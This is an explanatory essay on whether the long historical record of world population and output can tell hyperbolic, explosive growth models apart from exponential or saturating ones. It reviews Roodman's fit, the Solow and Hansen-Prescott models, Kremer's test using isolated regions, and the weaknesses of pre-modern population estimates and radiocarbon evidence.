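# Can the Long Historical Record Tell Explosive from Non-Explosive Growth Models?

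## What does it mean that historical data cannot tell growth models apart?

Economists measure world economic growth by the rise in gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Historians and economists have made rough estimates of population and output for the past twelve thousand years, and since 1960 a small number of researchers have fitted mathematical models to these figures. Several quite different models fit the past fairly well but predict very different futures. In some, growth speeds up without limit, while in others it stays at a steady percentage rate or slows down.

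David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traces gross world product from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. It plots output against the number of years remaining until 2047, with both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. If the line is extended, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and becomes infinite before 2047.

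The other figures are for income per person in the richest countries, usually represented by the United States. Charles Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that American income per person has grown at a fairly stable rate of about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts it at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly a seventeenfold rise. Another century at that rate would make the average American about seven times richer, a large change but far from explosive growth.

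Both records can be accurate. GWP is population times income per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs, and for most of history output grew because population did. The records conflict only when we use them to forecast. World population now grows at about 1 per cent a year, and that rate is falling, so GWP could explode this century only if income per person grew faster than its usual 2 per cent a year.

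### Levels, growth rates and the production function

The level of output is the amount an economy produces in a year, and the growth rate is the percentage by which that amount rises from one year to the next. In exponential growth the rate stays constant, so the level doubles at regular intervals, every 35 years at 2 per cent and every 23 at 3 per cent. In superexponential growth the rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports Roodman's figures, in which growth in gross world product (GWP) first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500.

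To explain such a pattern, economists start from a production function, an equation that gives output in terms of the inputs to it. A common form is

Y = A · K^a · L^b · X^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where Y is output, A technology, K capital (machines and buildings), L labour and X land and other fixed resources. Each exponent gives the percentage rise in output that follows a 1 per cent rise in that input; c is the land share. The exponents on capital, labour and land add up to one because of a simple thought experiment. Build a second farm on identical land, with identical tools and workers, and output doubles. The second farm needs no second stock of knowledge, since any number of people can use the same idea at once. Doubling technology as well therefore quadruples output.

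Land does not double, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. In the illustrative version in Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the land share is a tenth, so doubling everything except land multiplies output by about 3.7.

What happens next depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that their stock grows when output grows. Machines are accumulable because people can use part of their output to build more. Population was accumulable when food limited its size, and technology is accumulable if a richer or larger society does more research. In Roodman's simplest example, which leaves out land, an economy starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In the first generation every input grows from 1 to 2, and output rises fourfold, to 4. With four times as much to invest, every input then grows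 from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

### Four families of model

Exogenous growth models take technical progress and population growth as given. The standard example is Robert Solow's model of the 1950s. In it, investment adds capital, but once every worker has enough machines to operate, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so investment alone cannot keep growth going. In the long run, income per person grows at the same rate as technology, so a modeller who assumes 2 per cent technical progress gets 2 per cent growth in income per person. Roodman describes constant growth as something "injected into the Solow-Swan model". Most of the forecasts to 2100 that Davidson examined use models of this kind.

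Semi-endogenous models explain technology by research. In Jones's version

growth rate of technology = R^λ / A^β,

where R is the number of researchers, λ allows for duplicated effort, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. For technology to grow steadily, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which makes the long-run growth rate of technology equal to λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r: the percentage rise in technology that a lasting 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually brings. If r is one half and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by half a per cent. If the number of researchers stops growing, growth fades towards zero.

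Fully endogenous models set β to exactly zero, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever and a growing number produces accelerating growth. Economists call this a knife-edge condition because a small change in β changes how the model behaves. If β is slightly above zero, the model becomes semi-endogenous, and if β is slightly below zero, even a constant research effort sends technology to infinity in finite time. Both fully endogenous and semi-endogenous models can become explosive, meaning that their growth rate rises without limit when they are run forward, if population also responds to output. Davidson also uses "fully endogenous" for models in which every input except land responds to output, and those models are usually explosive.

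Saturating models contain a ceiling. The oldest is the logistic equation, which the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes for population as

dN/dt = (N/T) · (1 − N/M).

While N is small, the bracket is close to one and population grows exponentially at the rate 1/T. As N approaches the ceiling M, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. A modeller can add the same kind of limiting factor to an equation for accelerating growth.

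### The equation behind the explosion

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed in 1960 an equation that covers most of the accelerating curves in this literature. For a quantity y, such as population or GWP, with growth rate g, it reads

g = s · y^B.

Here s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. If B is zero, growth is exponential at the rate s. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with a power of the level and y reaches infinity at a finite date.

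The date follows from a short calculation. Since g is the growth rate of y, the equation says that dy/dt = s · y^(1+B). Define x = y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule dx/dt = −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt, and putting in the expression for dy/dt leaves dx/dt = −sB. So x falls in a straight line and hits zero at some date t_c, at which point y is infinite. Written out for y, the solution is

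y = (sB · (t_c − t))^(−1/B).

The time left is the present value of x divided by the speed at which it falls, or 1/(B · s · y^B). But s · y^B is just the current growth rate, so

time left = 1/(B · g).

The date of the explosion therefore depends only on the growth rate and B. At a growth rate of 3 per cent, the explosion is about 61 years away if B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, and about 33 years away if B = 1, the value von Foerster and his colleagues found for population.

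The acceleration is mild at first. With B = 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so an economy growing at 3 per cent today grows at 4.4 per cent once output has doubled and at 6.4 per cent once it has doubled again. Growth reaches 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", after about 55 years, when output is some 66 times its starting level. Output becomes infinite in the model about six years later.

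Roodman's median explosion date of 2047 is much less than 61 years away because his fitted curve grows faster today than the world economy does. By the formula alone, an explosion 28 years after 2019 would require growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 per cent a year. This comparison is rough because his full model adds random shocks and a depreciation term, but it agrees with his finding that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

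Nobody in this literature expects infinite output. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation omits something that eventually matters, such as the time innovations take to spread or the depletion of natural resources. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a hyperbola can describe a process very well until the process nears a ceiling.

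Ord points out that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of y, each doubling of y adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under the power law each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. With the logarithmic form, y stays finite at every date. Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology, one of the sources for Roodman's work, has solutions of this type. Evidence that growth has accelerated is therefore not enough to show that it would explode at some date, because that depends on the exact form of the equation.

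### Equivalence, identification and three questions about a fit

Two models are observationally equivalent on a data set when the data are about as probable under one as under the other, even if the models predict different futures. Econometricians also use a stricter definition, under which the two models must give the same probability to almost every possible set of observations (Dufour and Hsiao 2006, *Identification*). Growth models from different families rarely meet that standard. But a few dozen uncertain figures (Roodman's main series has 36) are not enough to tell two models apart if the figures are about as probable under both.

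A logistic curve is at first almost identical to the exponential it starts from. When the exponential has reached a hundredth of the logistic curve's ceiling, the logistic curve is 1 per cent below the exponential. When the exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the gap is 9 per cent. No estimate of ancient population is accurate to 1 per cent, so early data cannot show whether a ceiling exists, let alone where it is.

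Yakovenko fits a hyperbola to world population after 1700. In its simplest form, it gives population as 263 billion divided by the number of years left until 2030, so population becomes infinite in that year. To remove the infinity, he replaces the years left, d, with √(d² + 32²), which gives a peak of about 8.2 billion people in 2030. The two formulas differ by only 3 per cent in 1900, so a demographer who had only the data up to then could not have chosen between them. For 2023, the hyperbola gives 38 billion people and the rounded curve 8.0 billion, against an actual figure of 8.06 billion. The rounded curve's close match in 2023 is only weak evidence for it, because Yakovenko already knew about the recent slowdown when he chose the 32-year figure.

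Later data settled that case. Identification is a harder problem. A parameter is not identified if data of a given kind could not determine its value, however well the model fits. Lewbel (2018), in his survey *The Identification Zoo*, imagines a researcher with unlimited data of that kind. If the parameter would still be unknown, no method of estimation can help. His textbook example is the price and quantity of pig iron. In 1915 Philip Wright recognised that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve was a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More observations of price and quantity would only have given a more precise estimate of the same supply curve. Long-run growth may pose the same sort of problem, since an estimate of B combines the returns to research with the response of population to income and the limits that land imposes.

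Saying that a model "fits history" conflates whether its curve passes close to the data, whether its mechanism produced the data, and whether that mechanism still operates. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and jokingly predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The failure of the forecast does not show that the curve described earlier centuries badly, or even that its mechanism, in which more people produce and copy more innovations, was wrong for those centuries.

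For Davidson, the main question about the long record is whether the mechanism behind the acceleration still operates. He thinks a loop drove it: more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In a competing explanation, most of the change came from a single shift around the industrial revolution, and the early figures are too uncertain to decide between the two. But even if the loop is the right explanation, it broke in the richer countries from about 1880. Birth rates there fell as incomes rose (the demographic transition), so more output made people richer instead of more numerous.

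The same test applies to the 2 per cent trend. If the semi-endogenous account is right, steady growth has depended on a growing number of researchers, and population projections for this century make it hard to keep adding them. A mechanism that has broken down may also recover. Davidson argues that AI systems able to replace workers and researchers would restore the feedback loop, because more output would pay for more such systems.

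## How much do we know about population and output before 1800?

Each of the 36 GWP figures in Roodman's main series is an estimate of world population multiplied by an estimate of income per person. Before modern times, nobody measured either quantity for the whole world. Ancient China and Rome counted their people, but modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century and spread in the nineteenth. For most of the twelve thousand years the series covers, the estimates come from a handful of compilers who relied on scattered local evidence, one another's books and their own ideas of what ancient economies could support.

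### Where the population figures come from

The figures for the earliest dates come from Edward Deevey, an ecologist who published a population history of the last million years in *Scientific American* in 1960. He multiplied an assumed density by an assumed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres gives about a million people. Roodman considered Kenneth Weiss's 1984 estimate of half a million people for a still earlier period, but multiplying Weiss's own density by his area gives 9.65 million. Roodman kept Deevey's figures, though his preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE and so doesn't use them.

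The usual source for population from 10,000 BCE onwards is the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. The economist Michael Kremer used it in a 1993 paper that linked population growth to technical progress, and Roodman uses it too. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones acknowledged that they had nothing on which to base a calculation for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they still gave population totals for earlier dates.

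In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Timothy Guinnane (2021) worked out how McEvedy and Jones filled gaps in the population record. For some countries they started from the first census and worked backwards. For others they apparently picked a round growth rate and calculated the population from it. In their figures, population exactly doubled between 1 and 1000 CE in 35 per cent of countries. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their series starts in 400 BCE.

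Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who treat these entries as separate observations of separate countries. Growth modellers use only the world total. Errors in the country figures partly cancel in that total, but only if they are independent, and copying a growth rate from one country to its neighbours repeats the same error. McEvedy and Jones also put the world total about 100 million lower in 1 CE than in 1000 CE because, they said, this "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. If they had made the two totals equal, their book would show no growth over those thousand years. A curve fitted to their estimates therefore partly reproduces the one they had in mind when they chose the figures.

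Other series provide little independent check. Roodman lists 13 compilers between 1936 and 2001, whose world totals rarely differ by more than 30 per cent for the same date. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), the economist Bradford De Long thought them so close that it hardly mattered which he used, apart from one estimate for around 5000 BCE that is eight times the others. The totals are close because later authors copied earlier ones, adjusted them or extended them further back. As Guinnane points out, McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their own totals agreed with earlier ones largely by construction.

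Scholars who worked from separate evidence disagreed far more than the compilers of world totals did. Early twentieth-century estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact ran from 1.2 to 18 million, and later research narrowed the range only to 1.2–6.1 million. The 30 per cent spread among world totals mostly reflects how closely the compilers followed one another, so the true error could be much larger.

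The evidence is thinnest for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which makes up about four-fifths of the time between 10,000 BCE and today. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an informal but long review of the data, Ben Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's figures for this period to their origin. As far as he could tell, they all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

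### Output before 1500 is mostly population

Most long-run estimates of output come from Angus Maddison and De Long. Maddison, an economic historian, estimated world output for 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820 CE and for later dates, and De Long extended the record back to a million years ago. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, describes these as the only attempts that come close to best practice. But their population figures are not new evidence, because De Long took his from Kremer, and Maddison changed only 23 per cent of McEvedy and Jones's country figures for 1000 CE and 40 per cent of those for 1500.

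De Long used a Malthusian argument to estimate income per person. Under Malthusian conditions, higher income raises population until income per person falls back towards subsistence, so faster population growth is a sign of higher income. In data from the early nineteenth century to roughly the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long applied that slope to Kremer's population growth rates all the way back. Ancient growth rates were so low that the slope adds very little to estimated income. At 0.04 per cent a year, it adds about $47 to the income of a population that is not growing.

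Roodman doubts that the slope applies, because it comes from a period when people were escaping Malthusian conditions. De Long's results also don't match the figures Maddison later published for the early centuries. De Long has income per person rising from $404 in 1 CE to $494 in 1000 and $512 in 1500, so most of the growth came before 1000. Maddison has it falling from $467 to $453 by 1000 and then rising to $566 by 1500.

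De Long also raised output growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman leaves this adjustment out. He argues that quality and variety also improved between 800 and 1800, and that nobody can say by how much. Applying the correction only to the last two centuries makes the end of the curve steeper relative to earlier growth.

Roodman uses Maddison's figures for income per person where they exist and assumes $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumes that the logarithm of income per person rises in proportion to the logarithm of population. He notes that income per person in his series therefore falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell, whereas historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

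These methods make the early output figures circular. In Roodman's series, income per person rises from $400 to $467 in the ten thousand years before 1 CE, a gain of 17 per cent, so almost all the growth in output over that time is growth in McEvedy and Jones's population figures. Robin Hanson (2000), an economist who modelled the same record, explicitly reasoned that if consumption per head hardly changed before 1500, output can be estimated from population alone. That may well be a good approximation, but it means that the early output figures contain almost no evidence about income, and that a curve's fit to output does not separately confirm its fit to population.

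Guinnane describes another circularity in the population figures. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a population from their own judgement of how many people the economy could support. For Poland before the fourteenth century, they had only general ideas about likely densities. Maddison then preferred their African totals to older ones because McEvedy and Jones had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". Economic growth measured from these populations therefore largely reflects the compilers' opinions about growth.

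### What errors in levels do to growth rates

One database, HYDE, does publish error bands. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues built it for environmental modelling and describe it in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (2017). Roodman thinks its population figures add little to older sources, but he uses its error bands. He gives each observation a weight of 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the error band as a fraction, so uncertain figures count for less.

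| Date | HYDE error band | Resulting weight in Roodman's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1.00 |
| 2000 | ±1% | 1.00 |

The bands are rough. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues interpolate between these dates and do not assign probabilities to the bands. Taken literally, a band of 100 per cent includes a population of zero.

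Growth models need growth rates, and errors in levels affect those in a particular way. The average growth rate between two dates is approximately

g = ln(P₂/P₁) / T,

where P₁ and P₂ are the two populations and T is the number of years between them. If every figure is wrong by the same factor, the ratio P₂/P₁ does not change and neither does g. Trouble comes from errors that differ between dates. Suppose, in round numbers, that population was 200 million in 1 CE and 400 million in 1500, which means growth of 0.046 per cent a year. HYDE's bands are 75 per cent at the first date and, by interpolation, about 31 per cent at the second. At their extremes, they allow anything from a decline of 0.02 per cent a year to growth of 0.16 per cent.

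A single wrong figure can also create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one. If the total for 1 CE is too low by a factor of 1.5, growth over the next 1,500 years looks 0.027 percentage points a year faster than it was, which is more than half the rate in the example. Growth over the previous ten thousand years looks only 0.004 points slower, because the error is spread over a longer time. The figure for 1 CE is also the one that McEvedy and Jones chose with a curve in mind.

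Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's review, calculated how much the population estimate for 1 CE matters. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is implausible, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold rise over those ten thousand years, which Christiano finds far more plausible. He concluded that errors of this size would remove most of the evidence that growth accelerated between the spread of farming and 1500.

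Roodman's weights deal with only part of this problem. He justifies them by assuming that errors at different dates are independent. McEvedy and Jones filled long gaps with steady growth rates, so their errors are probably correlated. Their series therefore lacks many of the ups and downs of real populations, and a smooth curve will fit it better than it would fit the true history.

### What radiocarbon dates show

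Radiocarbon dates provide evidence about early population that does not depend on the compilers. Larger populations leave behind more datable material, such as charcoal and bone, so the number of dates from a period, corrected for material that has since decayed, gives a rough index of population. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) applies this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. It finds that population there grew by 0.041 per cent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. Studies of Australia and of early European farmers found similar rates. Over single centuries, however, the population of Wyoming and Colorado rose or fell more than ten times as fast as its long-run average.

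Zahid and colleagues point out that conventional population estimates give nearly the same average growth rate for each continent, 0.03 to 0.05 per cent a year. This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because over ten thousand years a twofold error in the first or last figure changes the average by only 0.007 percentage points. Two sources can also agree on the average and disagree badly about everything in between. Over such a long period, small differences in the average compound into large differences in population. Four million people growing at 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BCE would have become about 450 million by 1800, and at 0.05 per cent nearly 1.5 billion. The actual figure was about a billion.

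Regional studies show population fluctuating much more than the world series does. According to Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*, Stephen Shennan, Sean Downey and their colleagues sorted more than 13,500 dates into 12 European sub-regions and found large swings in population after farming arrived. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) describes population rising sharply with the first farms, about 8,100 years ago, and peaking some six centuries later. *A model of long-term population growth* (2024) summarises three decades of such work as showing long stretches of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, interrupted by declines and by plateaus that lasted from centuries to a few millennia.

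Conventional estimates for 1 to 1500 CE imply that population doubled every 500 to 2,000 years. Several regions seem to have grown about as fast during these surges, thousands of years earlier, so the apparent speed-up after 1 CE may not have been new. Garfinkel considers the radiocarbon series the best-founded early data and thinks they fit a long-standing hyperbolic trend slightly poorly.

Archaeologists disagree about how farming affected population growth. Zahid and colleagues found no difference in long-run growth between early farmers in Europe and foragers in North America. The 2024 summary describes growth that sped up in many regions after farming began, then slowed within a few centuries as births and deaths came back into balance. Both findings can be true if the bursts were short, and Zahid and colleagues allow for that. They also calculate that, with death rates like those of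 modern hunter-gatherers, women had to average 4.11 births to keep population growing at 0.04 per cent a year, and that 4.15 births would have doubled the growth rate. Skeletons and settlements cannot reveal a difference in fertility that small.

Radiocarbon evidence has weaknesses of its own. Zahid and colleagues ran simulations and found that several of the sharp peaks probably came from the curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar dates. Christiano doubts that the method can track changes in growth among people who were also changing how they lived, because a new way of life leaves different remains. Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one in three chance that these data are close to useless for telling continuous acceleration from a few separate jumps.

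### Better evidence after 1500

Parish registers and tax, wage and price records survive in larger numbers from the sixteenth century on, and they show how far the older figures can mislead. For England and Wales, the historians Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the reliable census of 1841 and used births, deaths and estimated migration to work back, year by year, to 1541. Guinnane compares their growth rates with those in the *Atlas*:

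| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% a year | 0.50% a year |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% a year | −0.07% a year |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% a year | 0.26% a year |

McEvedy and Jones estimated that England's population grew by 750,000 in each half of the seventeenth century, missing the stagnation of the second half. They also showed growth slowing after 1700, when it was picking up. England has some of the best records in the world, and few other countries' estimates can be checked this way.

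Income estimates have improved just as unevenly. For France, Leonardo Ridolfi got good coverage from 1280 by using wages and prices in documents such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral. The Maddison Project, a group of scholars who continue Maddison's work, now estimates that pre-industrial Europe was richer and grew more slowly than he thought. But world totals still depend heavily on his original estimates. Our World in Data's long-run series for world output, updated in July 2026, takes its historical data from Maddison's 2010 database and the Maddison Project's 2023 release.

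Garfinkel is fairly confident that the world economy grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, though he does not trust the exact shape of the growth curve. Population totals for most countries in those centuries are still guesses. Even in the 1970s, he recalls, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

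## Why do models with a fixed rate of technical progress fail before the industrial era?

The ancient figures may be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the simplest growth model misses them by far more than that. In the form that forecasters commonly use, Robert Solow's model has the production function

Y = K^a · (A · L)^(1−a),

where technology, A, now multiplies the work of each worker. The modeller chooses the growth rates of A and L. Since investment alone cannot keep growth going, output in the long run grows at the sum of the two chosen rates. With technology growing at 2 per cent a year and the workforce at 1 per cent, output grows at 3 per cent forever.

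Solow and Trevor Swan built the model to explain why the leading economies had grown fairly steadily over the previous decades, not to explain ancient economies. But nothing in the model makes either rate depend on the date or the size of the economy, so anyone who treats the rates as permanent has to accept what they imply for the past.

### Running the model backwards

World output in 2019 was $73.6 trillion. If it had grown at 3 per cent a year, compounded continuously, output a thousand years earlier would have been 73.6 trillion × e^(−30), or about $7. The model's population in 1019 is about 350,000, so each person would have lived on about two thousandths of a cent a year. In Roodman's series, the world had 265 million people and an output of $120 billion in 1000 CE.

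Output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a factor of 46,000 in about 12,000 years. A constant growth rate that matched both figures would be 0.09 per cent a year, at which output would double every 780 years. Actual growth since 1950 has averaged 3.8 per cent a year, more than 40 times as fast.

| Year | Roodman's series | 3% a year, back from 2019 | 0.09% a year, forward from 10,000 BCE |
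|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $78 billion | far less than a cent | $12 trillion |
| 1500 | $274 billion | $13 million | $46 trillion |
| 1700 | $397 billion | $5 billion | $55 trillion |
| 1820 | $741 billion | $188 billion | $62 trillion |
| 1913 | $2.8 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $67 trillion |

The 3 per cent curve fits the past century well and is within about a quarter of the estimate for 1870. In 1820 it is too low by a factor of four, and for earlier dates it soon becomes absurdly low. The 0.09 per cent curve is too high at every date between its two ends. It puts world output in Roman times at a level actually reached only around 1968. For the curve to be right, the estimate for 1 CE would have to be too low by a factor of about 155, but the HYDE database puts the error at that date at 75 per cent.

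### Could luck explain the difference?

Growth with a constant average rate could still look uneven if wars, plagues and inventions arrived at random. To test this, Roodman fitted an equation in which the growth rate can rise with output and random shocks push output up or down. The growth rate includes a term equal to s times output to the power B. Setting s to zero removes the acceleration and leaves steady average growth plus shocks. He then compared how probable the historical record is with and without that term.

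His test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of those two probabilities. If average growth were constant, the statistic would stay below 3.8 about 95 per cent of the time. Roodman ran the test on four versions of the series, starting in either 1 million or 10,000 BCE and using either annual or ten-yearly figures after 1950, and got values between 39.5 and 62.9. His preferred version gave 61.7, which, taken literally, means the record is about 25 trillion times as probable under the accelerating equation as under constant growth.

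The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the calculation ignores the probable correlation between errors in the early figures. The rejection of constant growth is much more reliable, since growth after 1820 was far faster than any plausible estimate of earlier growth. The evidence is weaker for a single country. Roodman had only 21 observations of French income per person, and the statistic was 5.8, enough to reject constant growth at the 5 per cent level but not at 1 per cent. The test also doesn't show that his accelerating equation is the right one, because any model with slow early growth and fast later growth would fit these data better than a constant rate.

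### Letting the rate vary

A model with exogenous technical progress can fit the historical record if the rate of progress changes over time. Roodman's series implies that output grew by 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, 0.3 per cent from 1500 to 1820 and 1.4 per cent from 1820 to 1913. If we choose a separate rate of technical progress for each interval, the model reproduces all three growth rates exactly.

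A model whose rate of technical progress can be set separately for each period would fit an invented history just as well as the historical record. If the compilers had reported a boom in 3000 BCE and a collapse in 1600, we would only need to choose different rates. Because the model could fit any record, its perfect fit is no evidence for it. It also can't forecast growth until somebody chooses a rate for the coming decades. Most of the forecasts that Davidson examined use a constant rate, as did the model that failed on the long record.

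### Two techniques with constant progress in each

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, found a more disciplined repair, which the *American Economic Review* published in its final form in 2002. Their economy produces a single good and knows two ways to make it. Family farms use land, and factories do not. With t counting periods of 35 years, roughly a generation, and X standing for land, the two production functions are

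farms: Y = 1.032^t · K^0.1 · L^0.6 · X^0.3

factories: Y = 1.518^t · K^0.4 · L^0.6.

Productivity rises by 3.2 per cent per generation on farms and by 51.8 per cent in factories. Both rates stay fixed, but the share of the economy using each technique changes.

At first, everybody farms. Population rises with output, so income per person stays the same and better technology only supports more people. If population and capital both grow by a factor of G each generation, output grows by a factor of 1.032 × G^0.7, because land is fixed and technology improves by 3.2 per cent. Income per person stays constant only if output also grows by a factor of G, so G is about 1.11. Population therefore grows by about 11 per cent per generation, or 0.3 per cent a year.

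Factories open when they can cover their costs. Hansen and Prescott show that this happens when

1.518^t > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6,

where w is the wage and r the rent on capital. The right-hand side is the cost of the labour and capital that a factory would need to produce one unit of output if its productivity were 1. In the farming economy w and r are constant, so the right-hand side is constant too, while the left-hand side grows every generation. Sooner or later the factories become profitable. The industrial revolution is therefore inevitable in the model, and it needs no change in people's tastes, in government policy or in the pace of invention. Once most production has moved to factories, land no longer holds income down, and output per worker doubles every generation, or grows by 2 per cent a year.

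Hansen and Prescott chose most of these numbers to match known facts. The farm productivity rate reproduces population growth of about 0.3 per cent a year before 1800, and the factory rate reproduces the growth of income per person in industrial countries after the Second World War. They set labour's share at 0.6 in both techniques because they lacked good data for the earlier period, and they picked the small exponent on farm capital after trying several low values. For population, they used figures that Robert Lucas had collected. Population growth rises until living standards are twice the Malthusian level, when population doubles every 35 years. Population growth then falls, reaching zero when living standards are 18 times the Malthusian level.

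In the simulation, farms use less than 1 per cent of labour and capital within three generations of the first factories. Land loses value relative to output, as it did in the United States, where the value of farmland fell from 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9 per cent in 1990. English history also fits the farming phase fairly well. The real wage in 1264 was about the same as its average for 1750–1800. Between 1410 and 1510, when plague had left the population about a third below its trend, wages were more than 50 per cent above normal. A model in which people share a fixed amount of land predicts this.

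But the model assumes that factory technology improves by about 1.2 per cent a year even when nobody uses it, so factory productivity would have risen some 700-fold between 1250 and 1800 in a country with no factories. The date of the switch depends on how productive factories were at the start, which the theory does not explain. Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions and policies may explain why England industrialised before China, which may have had more useful knowledge, but their model leaves both factors out. They also acknowledge that they do not explain why birth rates fell.

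The model also fails in the distant past, because a single switch can account for only one change in the growth rate. The farming economy grows at a constant 0.3 per cent a year, close to the growth rate of world population between 1500 and 1820. Extending that rate backwards from the billion people alive in 1820 gives a world population of one in about 5100 BCE. A slower rate would fit the early figures but not the later ones. Hansen and Prescott calibrated their model to England after 1250, so this criticism applies to extending it over the whole record, not to their original aim.

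### Regions cut off from one another

All these models assume that the pace of invention does not depend on the number of people, which is hard to test with a single data series for the whole world. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested this assumption by comparing societies that had no contact with one another. When the ice age ended, around 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. They also cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland and isolated Flinders Island, a much smaller island in the strait between them.

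Kremer argued that a region with more inventors should advance faster because people can share ideas freely. In 1500, just after Columbus, the regions' technological ranking matched their order by size. In Kremer's description, reprinted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with farming, cities and the Aztec and Maya calendars. Mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even some of their tools, such as the boomerang and bone needles. According to Collins's *More people, more ideas*, a summary of Kremer's paper, Kremer also found that population density rose with land area across all five regions, including Flinders Island.

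Density serves as a measure of technology here because of Malthusian conditions. Suppose output is A · L^b · X^(1−b), where L is population and X land. Income per person is then A · (X/L)^(1−b). Population adjusts until this equals the subsistence income m, which gives

L/X = (A/m)^(1/(1−b)).

In these models, population density depends on technology but not on a region's area. If technology advanced at the same rate everywhere, set outside the model, regions that started with similar tools and similar land would have ended up with similar densities. Tasmania would have been as densely populated as mainland Australia. We could give each region its own rate, but then the model could fit any ranking of regions, and the match between technology and size would be a coincidence. Hansen and Prescott's model has the same problem because population size doesn't affect either of its rates of progress.

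If all 120 possible rankings of the five regions were equally likely, the predicted one would come up less than 1 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because Kremer knew the ranking before he wrote the model and the regions differed in much more than size. Land area also has to stand in for the starting populations, since nobody counted them 12,000 years ago.

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) offers a rival explanation. Eurasia had many more domesticable wild plants and large animals than the Americas, and Australia had almost none. Farming led to surpluses, cities and specialists, and then to new technology. Larger land masses tend to have more species, so this theory gives much the same ranking as Kremer's for the top three regions, and three cases are too few to tell the two theories apart.

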